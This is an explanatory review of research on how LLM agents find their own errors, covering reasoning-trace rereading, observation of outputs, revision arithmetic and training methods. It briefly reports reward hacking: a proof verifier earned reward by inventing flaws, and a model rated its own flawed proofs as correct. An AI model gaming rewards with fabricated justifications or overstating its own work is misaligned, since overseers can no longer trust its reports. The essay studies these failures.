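# How LLM agents find their own errors: rereading their reasoning versus observing their outputs

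## Two kinds of evidence an agent has about its own work

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop, in which it reasons about a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a program interpreter, and receives the results. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with air travel. A model can explain how to book a flight, while an agent can fill in the forms on the airline's website and complete the purchase. Agents make mistakes, often with nobody watching, so it matters whether an agent can find its own errors before it hands over the work.

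An LLM agent can look for errors in its work by rereading the reasoning that led to it. It can also observe what the work does when a browser renders it, a test runs it, or another system responds to it.

### The agent loop

Each turn of the loop has three parts. The model first writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, about what to do next. It then issues an action, such as a search query or a command to run a file. The harness, the software that runs the model's tools and controls what enters its context, carries out the action and returns an observation, such as a page of search results, an error message or a screenshot. The context is everything the model receives as input when it produces the next step. The harness normally adds the trace, action and observation to the context before the next turn begins.

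*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an agent's context at step *t* as the sequence of observations and actions so far, (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which the model uses to choose its next action. It also lets the model take a kind of action called a "thought", which only adds text to the context. A thought doesn't change the outside world, so it returns no observation. An agent that only reasons about whether its program runs may work out consequences it had overlooked, but it gets no new evidence from the program itself.

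Reflection is a step in which a model examines work already done and decides whether to change it. In trace-based reflection, the only evidence is the model's own reasoning and drafts. Observation-based reflection also uses an observation of what the action or the artifact did. An artifact is the thing the agent is making, such as a program, a web page or a set of slides.

Both approaches took shape within about eight months. ReAct, from October 2022, interleaved reasoning with lookups in Wikipedia. In a manual review of failures on a question-answering test, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures with chain of thought alone and none of ReAct's, though other reasoning errors made up a larger share of ReAct's failures (47% against 16%). In March 2023, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it for up to four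 rounds, with no outside observation. The same month, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added an evaluator that scored each attempt, using test results among other signals, and a memory where the agent kept written lessons for the next attempt. In May, *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) had a model check its answers against a search engine or a code interpreter before correcting them. The models in these papers are long out of date, but these are still the basic designs.

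### One slide, three faults

Suppose a manager asks an agent for a slide giving the company's 2025 sales and its number of stores. The agent takes the figures from a summary document and writes the slide in HTML. Slide-making agents such as DeepPresenter do similar work. The slide has three faults. The text is too long for its box and runs off the bottom. The sales figure, $4.2 million, is for 2024. The agent copied the store count, 112, correctly from the summary, but the summary has a typo, and the company actually has 121 stores.

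The overflow is hard to find by reading the HTML, which specifies the text, its font size and a box 200 pixels high, but not how many lines the text will fill. That depends on the typeface and on where the browser breaks the lines, which it calculates only when it draws the page. An agent can estimate the text's height from the source, but it can see the actual height in a screenshot.

The same screenshot doesn't reveal that the sales figure is wrong unless the slide also happens to carry the label "2024", because "$4.2 million" looks as tidy as the right number would. But the agent wrote in its trace that it was taking the figure from the 2024 column, and the request was for 2025. The agent can find the error by rereading its trace against the request, without taking any further action.

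Neither the trace nor the slide can show the agent that its store count is wrong. The trace accurately records that the agent copied 112 from the summary, and the slide shows 112. The agent has to check another source, such as the company's register of stores. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve agents through written feedback, makes this point more generally. When an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, feedback from inside the model cannot identify what is missing. Checking the register also counts as observation-based reflection, because it returns an observation, but the agent has to observe something that can reveal the error, which more screenshots of the slide would not do.

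### Noticing, locating and repairing

Even with the right evidence in its context, an agent must still notice that something is wrong, locate the cause, and fix it. On the slide, it must notice that the last line is cut off and trace this to the fixed height of the box, when the font size or an overlong sentence could equally be to blame. It must then write new HTML in which the text fits and nothing else has moved out of place. Tayal and colleagues warn in particular that an agent with accurate tool output may still attribute the failure to the wrong cause.

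LLMs can sometimes correct reasoning errors that they fail to find. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 reasoning traces with the first mistake marked, on tasks as simple as putting words in alphabetical order. The best of the five models they tried, GPT-4, gave the right location (or rightly reported no mistake) 52.87% of the time. When the researchers supplied the location, however, accuracy rose on all five tasks. Madaan and colleagues had found the same problem in mathematics, where Self-Refine gained almost nothing. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gains exceeded 5% once an outside source indicated which answers were wrong.

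In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) removed the need for models to notice that they had made an error. An oracle, a checker with access to the correct answer, flagged each wrong answer, and the model then had to find the first bad step and restart from just before it. When their reasoning was split into separate steps from the outset, eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters gained 20 to 40% over ordinary chain of thought. So the 2023 finding by Tyen and colleagues that models could not locate errors was at least partly due to how the reasoning trace was laid out.

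Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separately measured how often models noticed their errors on school mathematics problems and how often they repaired them, using models that were already old. Of its 148 wrong solutions, Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 as wrong (about 10%) but corrected 43 (29%). GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 82% of its errors and corrected 27%. Claude 3 Haiku probably repaired more errors than it noticed because, as Li also suggests, a model asked to check its work solves the problem again and sometimes gets the right answer. The 82% may overstate GPT-3.5 Turbo's ability to detect errors, because Li asked the detection question only about wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%, but that habit would lead it to change many correct answers to wrong ones.

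### The arithmetic of revision

That damage has a simple formula. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right before revision. Let the breakage rate *b* be the share of right answers that revision makes wrong, and the repair rate *c* the share of wrong answers that it makes right. Then

new accuracy = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Accuracy after revision is *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*c*, where *p* is the accuracy before revision, *b* is the fraction of right answers that revision breaks, and *c* is the fraction of wrong answers that it fixes. If *p* = 0.80, *b* = 0.06 and *c* = 0.20, accuracy after revision is 0.752 + 0.040 = 0.792. Out of 1,000 answers, revision fixes 40 of the 200 wrong ones but breaks 48 of the 800 right ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 79.2%.

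Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*c* is larger than *pb*, which means the correction rate *c* must be more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the breakage rate *b*. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this multiplier rises steeply with the starting accuracy *p*, from 3 at 0.75 to 19 at 0.95. At 0.95, revision lowers accuracy if the breakage rate is above 1 in 19, even if it repairs every error. A more accurate agent therefore needs a more careful reviser. At the example's rates, revision raises an agent that starts at 60% to 64.4% but lowers one that starts at 95% to 90.3%.

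Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports a real case close to the example. Llama-3.1-70B answered 3,270 yes/no reading questions, then reconsidered each answer with no new evidence. It corrected 122 of its 349 errors (35.0%) but changed 159 of its 2,921 right answers to wrong ones (only 5.4%). Overall, its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

Repeated rounds of self-correction do not necessarily help. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same formula to each round, assuming that the two rates for a given question stay constant. Accuracy then converges on *c*/(*b* + *c*), whatever its starting value. If every question had the rates in the example, that would be 0.20/0.26, or about 77%. The agent that began at 80% would keep falling towards 77%, while an agent that began at 60% would rise towards it.

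A study that reports only accuracy before and after revision doesn't show how often the model repaired wrong answers or how often it broke right ones. Reitich discusses a published result in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. The model may have repaired none of its 9 wrong answers and broken 8 right ones, or repaired all 9 and broken 17, or anything in between. A model that repairs nothing needs a different remedy from one that repairs every error but breaks more right answers.

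The values of *b* and *c* depend on the task, the instruction and, most importantly here, the material the reviser is given to read, so they are not fixed properties of a model either. An observation can help on either side of the formula, by exposing a fault that the agent would have missed or by giving it grounds to leave good work alone. More material can also do harm. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt included a helper artifact from another model, with everything else the same, the reviser broke 100.

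### What is read, and who reads it

The reader of the evidence can also vary. An agent may examine its work in the same context that produced it, with all its earlier reasoning still in view. Or the harness may pass the work to a separate evaluator, which can be another instance of the same model, provided it had no part in making the work and judges it in a fresh context. Two kinds of reader and two kinds of evidence give four arrangements, shown here for the slide.

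| | Evidence: trace | Evidence: observation |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader: same context** | The agent rereads its reasoning and its HTML | The agent takes a screenshot and examines it in the session where it wrote the HTML |
| **Reader: fresh context** | A separate evaluator reads the agent's reasoning and HTML | A separate evaluator examines the screenshot alongside the request |

Studies often compare an agent rereading its own trace with a separate evaluator observing the output, so both the reader and the evidence change. Suppose the agent catches 20 faults in 100 and the evaluator, given a screenshot, catches 50. The improvement may come from the screenshot, the fresh reader, or only the two in combination. Giving the original agent the screenshot helps narrow this down. If it then catches 48, a builder can do without the separate evaluator. To find out whether evidence and reader reinforce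 each other, a study needs to test both readers with each kind of evidence.

Some early experiments kept the model the same and varied the evidence. Gou and colleagues ran CRITIC with its prompt unchanged but without its search engine, so the model had to make up its own evidence. On one set of factual questions, ChatGPT's first answers were right 51.8% of the time. Revision raised this to 55.2% without search and 62.0% with it, so most of the improvement came from the search results. On school mathematics, revision raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.0% without the code interpreter and to 78.2% with it, so most of the improvement did not depend on the interpreter.

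Shinn and colleagues similarly tested the parts of Reflexion separately, using GPT-4 on 50 hard Rust programming problems. The plain model solved 60%. Reflection without tests lowered this to 52%, tests without written reflection left it at 60%, and the two together raised it to 68%. The drop to 52% seems to have happened because the agent broke correct programs. Without test results, it could not tell when a program was already correct, and it kept editing. Even this fairly clean comparison changed two things, however, because removing the tests took away both the evidence of errors and the signal to stop.

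To isolate the reader's effect on a judgment, an experiment has to keep the evidence the same. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) comes close to this with its finding that models rated identical outputs as more correct when they appeared as the models' own work.

An experiment can easily change both the reader and the evidence by accident. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. In one condition, the reviewer had the full history of the session that produced the piece. In another, a fresh session received only the finished piece. The fresh session was therefore a different reader with different evidence, since it lacked the production history. In the revised analysis, it had no significant advantage over a single review in the original session (*p* = 0.26). If there had been a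 clear gap, attributing it to the reader or the evidence would have required a condition that Song did not run, in which a fresh session reads the whole production history.

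## What rereading a chain of thought corrects

A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Much of that text looks like checking, as when the model reaches an answer, writes "wait", and works through the problem again. A developer can also prompt any model to criticise and rewrite its finished answer. Both are trace-based reflection, because the model has only its own text to go on. But a reasoning model starts checking without being prompted, whereas a prompt to look for mistakes can push a model towards changing its answer. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately.

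### Reflection inside a single trace

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what these internal checks achieve. They collected solutions from eight reasoning models of 7 to 685 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks, ranging from the fairly easy Math500 to the competition problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. Each model produced 3,427 rollouts, or complete attempts, including repeated attempts at the problems in the smaller sets (32 per problem for AIME).

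To find out when a model first had an answer, the researchers gave each trace to another LLM as a list of numbered lines. This extractor picked out every line that stated an answer to the question, or that left only a trivial step to one. It didn't have to solve the problem, and a separate program checked whether each candidate answer was right. Human annotators accepted about 94% of 426 candidates from 100 rollouts. The researchers counted the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection.

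Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning that the model kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens (the word fragments that LLMs read and write), yet final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers. The models also reflected more on problems they were more likely to get right. For example, Qwen3-8B stated an answer about seven times per trace on Math500, but fewer than four times on AIME 2025, where it made many more mistakes.

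The 2% is a share of all reflections, most of which follow an answer that is already right, so it doesn't measure how often reflection corrects a wrong one. The accuracy figures give a better idea of that. Qwen3-8B's first answers were right 81.2% of the time and its final answers 84.7%, so reflection removed 3.5 of the 18.8 points of error, or nearly a fifth. Its accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.4% on Math500, which removed two thirds of the errors, but only from 81.7% to 82.1% on AIME 2024, which removed about 2% of them. All eight models show this contrast between easy and hard problems.

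Part of the Math500 gain may not be real. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate result for a first answer, the count credits the model with correcting an error it never made. About 6% of extractions are faulty and only 7.8% of first answers are wrong, so these mistakes could inflate the gain considerably.

Kang and colleagues also cut the reflections off by ending Qwen3-8B's reasoning at its first candidate answer. The model used 29.9% fewer tokens and lost 3.8 points of accuracy, close to the 3.5 points they had attributed to reflection in their count. Cutting reflections more selectively loses less accuracy. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) noticed that models tend to give the first word of a reflection a lower probability when the reflection merely affirms what came before. They blocked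 the word "wait" whenever a model gave it a low probability. This shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, with almost no change in accuracy.

### Why reflective traces make good training data

Models improve when they train on long traces full of reflections, which is odd if reflections correct so little. To investigate, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on traces from Qwen3-8B. They made six training sets by cutting each trace after its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to its sixth. Every example ended in a correct answer, and every set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the longest traces covered about half as many problems as the set with the shortest.

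The models trained on six candidates per trace beat those trained on one by 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this and later corrections for 0.3. The split was less lopsided with traces from DeepSeek-R1, where first answers accounted for 2.65 of 3.8 points. The researchers suggest that first answers may improve because reflections expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

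The models also did not learn to correct errors from examples of correction. When the researchers varied the share of training traces containing a correction from 0 to 100%, accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points, with no clear trend. Whatever the share, the answer after a wrong candidate answer was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, had a similar effect in the two models that the researchers compared before and after it. First answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

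These results leave out any correction that a model makes before it first states an answer. If a model sets up an equation wrongly, notices two lines later and starts again, it has corrected itself, but the answer it reaches is counted as its first try. This omission is large, since Qwen3-8B generated about three quarters of its tokens on AIME 2025 before its first candidate answer.

*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this earlier stretch of reasoning. It defines the recoverability of a partial trace as the probability that the model reaches the right answer from that point, estimated by having the model finish the trace many times and counting the successes. In one trace from Qwen3-14B, recoverability fell from 0.891 to 0.188, but no single step produced a statistically clear drop. The average step lowered it by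 about 0.05, and reliably detecting a change that small would take roughly 1,600 continuations from before the step and as many from after it. There may be no single obvious mistake for a model to find when it rereads such a trace.

### A prompted second pass

Early evidence on prompted revision was mostly negative. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) tested models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on mathematics, commonsense and multi-step factual questions. Accuracy improved when the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, but fell on every benchmark when the models had to decide for themselves.

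The formula for accuracy after revision shows why using the correct answers made such a difference. If the experimenters stop as soon as an answer is right, the model never revises a right answer. The breakage rate is then zero by design, so accuracy cannot fall, and even a model that guessed at random on its second pass would appear to correct itself.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that this was one of several ways studies had overstated self-correction. Some studies also began with a weak prompt, so the second pass may only have recovered what a better first prompt would have produced. The review found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enabled models to correct themselves in general tasks. There were exceptions when a model could split its response into parts and check each one,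 such as when a question asks for a list.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), which came out in the same month as the review, was more favourable. It argued that models could correct themselves if the prompt was unbiased and the temperature, which controls how random the output is, was zero. The experiments covered four models and six datasets, but much of the analysis used a single commonsense test, and the results had no error bars.

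Results for newer models are more mixed. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, from Mistral Large to Gemini Pro, on SAT, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable to satisfy a list of logical clauses. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. The paper also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, and 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Self-Refine and similar methods on tasks that included the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24.

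Both studies report how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong as shares of all the items. Dividing these by the shares that were wrong or right to begin with gives the repair and breakage rates:

| Model and task | Right before | Breakage rate | Repair rate | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 0.5% | 68% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25% | 85.1% |
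| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 77% | 12% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 with Self-Refine | 17.3% | 65% | 33% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Game of 24 with Self-Refine | 84.7% | 45% | 33% | 52.0% |

On the Game of 24, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and GPT-4o changed a larger share of its right answers to wrong ones. Yet GPT-4o's accuracy nearly doubled, while DeepSeek-R1's fell by more than 32 points, because GPT-4o started at 17.3% and DeepSeek-R1 at 84.7%. Revision raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers corrected is large enough relative to the share of right answers spoiled. That ratio must be more than about 0.2 for a model starting at 17.3%, and more than 5.5 for one starting at 84.7%. Studies of weak and strong models can therefore reach opposite conclusions about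 the same prompt even if the models revise equally well.

Claude Haiku 4.5's 2.5-point gain on HLE hardly counts as error correction. The model kept 23% of its right answers and turned 12% of its wrong ones into right ones, so its second answer depended only weakly on its first. Its score rose because it had few right answers to lose, and the gain was not statistically significant.

### Task, prompt and baseline

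SAT had by far the most consistent gains. All five models improved, and the highest breakage rate was 6%, for Mistral Large. A model that checks the clauses one at a time can confirm that an assignment is correct, which gives it a reason to keep it. But the Game of 24 is also easy to check with a little arithmetic, and DeepSeek-R1 still broke 45% of its correct answers there.

The prompts probably explain some of this. For SAT, Stav and colleagues told the model to check each clause and allowed it to declare the assignment correct. Self-Refine prompts the model more generally for feedback and a rewrite. Wan and colleagues propose Self-Thought, which omits the criticism. The model first restates the task as a template of its variables and constraints, then solves it again using the template and its previous answer. On the Game of 24, this raised DeepSeek-R1's repair rate to 80% and cut its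 breakage rate to 13%, but its accuracy rose by only one point. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 38.8% to 87.8%. Averaged over five tasks, Self-Refine lowered the accuracy of three of the four main models, while Self-Thought raised it for all four.

Some models treat a request to review their work as a request to change it. In Codenames, a word game in which one player gives clues to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of its clues on the second pass, even though the prompt explicitly allowed it to keep a good clue. Its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

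Weak baselines are still a problem. On BBEH, Stav and colleagues' first prompt described the model as an answering engine and asked for a short answer or a single letter. The prompt for the final revision allowed it to think step by step. The gain from revision therefore includes whatever the model would have gained by reasoning at greater length the first time.

This also complicates the paper's result about which tasks benefit most from revision. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated each of the 23 BBEH tasks for how much reasoning it needs and how easy its answers are to verify. Revision helped more on tasks that scored highly on either measure (rank correlations of 0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for verifiability). It raised scores by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations. But permission to reason should also help most on tasks that need a lot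 of reasoning. On HLE, where both passes asked for reasoning, only two of the five models improved significantly.

The baseline matters even more in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which tested self-correction methods with a benchmark called *CorrectBench*, using about 100 questions from each of several datasets. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing should get about 25% right. A baseline below that suggests that something besides poor reasoning, perhaps the answer format, lowered the initial scores.

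On school mathematics, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7%, but a single pass with a chain-of-thought prompt reached 92.0%. Reflexion without its external tools lost 18.8 points on the same questions. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, gained little from any of these methods. The averages don't show how many wrong answers each method corrected or how many right answers it made wrong.

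Recent studies still use outside knowledge of which answers are wrong, though they are open about it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight leading models of the time to write trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer. LLM judges identified the questions that broke the rules, and the models revised only those, so revision could not spoil a question that had already passed. The pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, a repair rate of about 27%. When a revision failed, it failed in the same way as the original about 85% of the time. The researchers conclude that many of the successes were lucky second attempts, since a model that had understood its mistake should at least have made a different one.

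In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters even more help by showing them the correct answer to each question they had got wrong. The models wrote themselves a hint that did not reveal the answer, then tried again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points. This suggests that these models struggled to explain what had gone wrong even when they knew the correct answer, though larger models might do better.

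### Do stronger models repair fewer of their errors?

Li's experiments on school mathematics, which separated noticing errors from repairing them, also found that the most accurate of three models repaired the smallest share of its errors. The paper calls this the "Accuracy-Correction Paradox". DeepSeek-Chat's first answers were right 94% of the time, but it repaired only 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 66% of the time and repaired 27% of its errors, while Claude 3 Haiku was right 70% of the time and repaired 29%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. About 62% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors were slips in calculation, which are easy to catch on a second look. Only 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's errors were such slips, and most of the rest came from misreading the problem or from faulty logic.

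This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and repaired 5. The 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. The models also classified their own errors, which Li's other results suggest they do badly. And each model revised a different set of wrong answers. The problems a 94% accurate model gets wrong are likely to be harder than those a 66% accurate model gets wrong, so the comparison can't show whether the stronger model is worse at revising. Testing that would require the models to revise the same errors.

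The newer results from Stav and colleagues do not show the paradox consistently. On SAT, repair rates rose from 50% for Mistral Large, the least accurate model, to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini had very few errors to repair. The most accurate model also repaired a larger share than the least accurate one on HLE and on the multiple-choice part of BBEH. On the rest of BBEH the order was reversed, with Gemini 3 Pro repairing 9% and Mistral Large 15%. The instruction to answer briefly may have contributed to this reversal, because a model that reasons internally before it answers, whatever the prompt says, has less to gain when a later prompt allows it to reason.

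### Training a model to check its reasoning

The training methods that Kang and colleagues examined rewarded right final answers or had models imitate traces that contained them, but neither directly rewarded accurate checking. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, rewarded accurate checking of mathematical proofs, where a right final answer is not enough because it can rest on wrong reasoning. They found that a model that both wrote and assessed a proof tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. This resembles the self-correction blind spot, in which a model misses errors in its own work that it would correct in someone else's.

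The researchers began by training the verifier. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs. But the verifier could earn full reward by correctly giving a bad proof a low score but inventing flaws to justify it. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws existed and supported the score. When they added its judgment to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

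The proof-writing model then had to produce a proof and an assessment of it. Let *s* be the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* the score that the model gave itself, and *m* the quality of its written assessment. As long as the output followed the required format, the reward was

0.76*s* + 0.24*m*(1 − |*s′* − *s*|)

Suppose the proof is fundamentally flawed, so *s* = 0. If the model rates it perfect (*s′* = 1), the reward is zero. If it rates the proof 0 and describes the flaws accurately, it earns 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes, but when it can't fix them, it still earns more by reporting them accurately than by claiming the proof is correct.

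Shao and colleagues then let the model revise its proofs up to seven times based on its own assessments, stopping if it gave itself a perfect score. On 31 problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, the proofs' average score from the researchers' own verifier rose substantially as they allowed more rounds. The proofs that the model rated as its best also scored well above its average, so its self-assessments distinguished good proofs from bad ones.

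Mathematicians graded the model's competition results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These results took much more computation, because the model started with 64 proofs of each problem, produced 64 analyses of each proof, and refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. All the evidence was still written reasoning, with no outside tool to check it, but this large search involved far more checking than a model briefly rereading its own work.

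Xiong and colleagues trained a model to check each step before building on it. They left the model's weights unchanged and added an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is active only during checking. After the model writes a step, the adapter scores it. If the score is too low, the model discards the step and tries again from the same point, up to a fixed number of rejections. Rejected steps never enter the context, so they can't cause errors in later steps.

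To get training examples, the researchers looked for the first step at which recoverability had clearly fallen below a set fraction of its starting value. They labelled that step "reject" and the clearly sound steps before it "accept". They left out everything after it, because a later step may be reasonable in itself and still have little chance of success. Further training then rewarded the adapter when its decisions led to correct final answers.

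On five sets of competition problems, average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 64.6% for Qwen3-14B, from 56.7% to 66.8% for gpt-oss-20b, and from 25.1% to 30.5% for a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models generated 21% to 40% more tokens. Rejecting steps at random left Qwen3-14B's accuracy unchanged, lowered the smaller model's by 4.2 points and raised gpt-oss-20b's by 3.6, so most of the gain came from choosing the right steps to reject. Simply forcing the models to reason for longer raised accuracy by 2.8 points for gpt-oss-20b and lowered it for the other two.

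A majority vote over eight complete solutions did slightly worse than the adapter for two of the models and better for gpt-oss-20b (70.6%). It used more than seven times as many tokens as a single solution. The adapter needs no outside verifier when it runs, but its training depended on problems with known answers, which are much easier to find in mathematics than in most work people give to agents.

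## Why a model overlooks its own errors, and what a fresh reader changes

When a model approves its own flawed work, as Shao and colleagues' proof writer did, it may lack the knowledge to recognise the error, or it may fail to apply what it knows to its own text. A model that lacks the knowledge needs better evidence or a better reader, but for one that only fails to apply it, changing how the harness presents the work might be enough.

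### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these possibilities by placing the same error in two different parts of a conversation. Each test item has a question and a wrong answer. In one condition, the wrong answer is in the user's message, and the model replies to it. In the other, the same words are at the start of the model's own turn, as if it had just written them, and the model carries on from there. Tsui counts how often the model reaches the right final answer in each condition, and defines the self-correction blind spot as

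blind spot = 1 − (correction rate in the model's own turn) / (correction rate in the user's message)

The blind spot is 0% if a model corrects errors in its own turn as often as errors in the user's message, and 100% if it never corrects errors in its own turn. On very easy questions, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of errors in the user's message and 42.7% in its own turn, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%. Because the measure is a ratio, it can be large when the difference in accuracy is small. On the hardest questions, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18.1% of errors in the user's message and 2.0% in its own turn, which is a gap of 16 points but a blind spot of 89%.

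The benchmark has three sets of errors. The easiest has 286 one-step questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, with an obviously wrong answer. The next has 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. The hardest has 448 solutions to more advanced problems, with errors that LLMs had really made. Across the three sets, the blind spot averaged 64.5% for 14 open non-reasoning models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Their average correction rates were:

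| Error set | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own turn | Own turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Advanced mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

These models know what 1 + 1 is, so ignorance can't explain their failures on the easiest set. In that set, the inserted text was already a complete answer and nobody had asked the model to check it, so a model could fail just by ending its turn. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model rechecks an answer unprompted, which is a different skill from reviewing work on request.

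Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" helped less. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores only measure how often models repair errors. They don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

### Training, reasoning models and steering

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that models learn from after their initial training. People tend to write and prefer polished answers, so these examples rarely show anyone making a mistake and correcting it. In five widely used instruction datasets, the median example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two datasets of reasoning-model output, the medians were 30 and 170 such words.

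To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces of a kind that contains corrections. The blind spot fell by 76.0%, although over 98% of the traces were unrelated to mathematics. Part of the fall came from the model getting worse at correcting errors in the user's message, which also lowers the ratio. On school mathematics, its correction rate for those errors dropped from 65.2% to 55.6%. But its correction rate for errors in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, so most of the fall came from better self-correction.

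Reasoning models, which train on many such traces, had little or no blind spot. One of them, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, corrected slightly more school mathematics errors in its own turn (91.6%) than in the user's message (88.9%). Qwen3-14B can run with its reasoning switched on or off. Averaged over the three sets, it corrected 84.3% of errors in its own turn with reasoning on, 11.7% with reasoning off, and 86.8% with reasoning off and "Wait" added.

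Tsui also changed the activations of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model uses to represent each token. Tsui recorded them at the end of each error, once with the error in the model's own turn and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the differences to get a direction that distinguishes the two cases. Subtracting this direction while Llama processed an error in its own turn raised its correction rate on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, whereas a random direction of the same size had no effect. Subtracting the same direction raised Llama's rate on one-step questions from 13.6% to 48.6%. Qwen's rate on school mathematics rose less, from 19.0% to 31.4%.

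This is good evidence that the role an error appears under affects whether these models correct it. Authorship and position in the conversation changed together, though, so position alone could explain the effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

### Errors the models made themselves

The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted into the models' responses. Tsui also collected errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made on their own in answering math and factual questions. When Tsui showed each model its wrong answers in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors.

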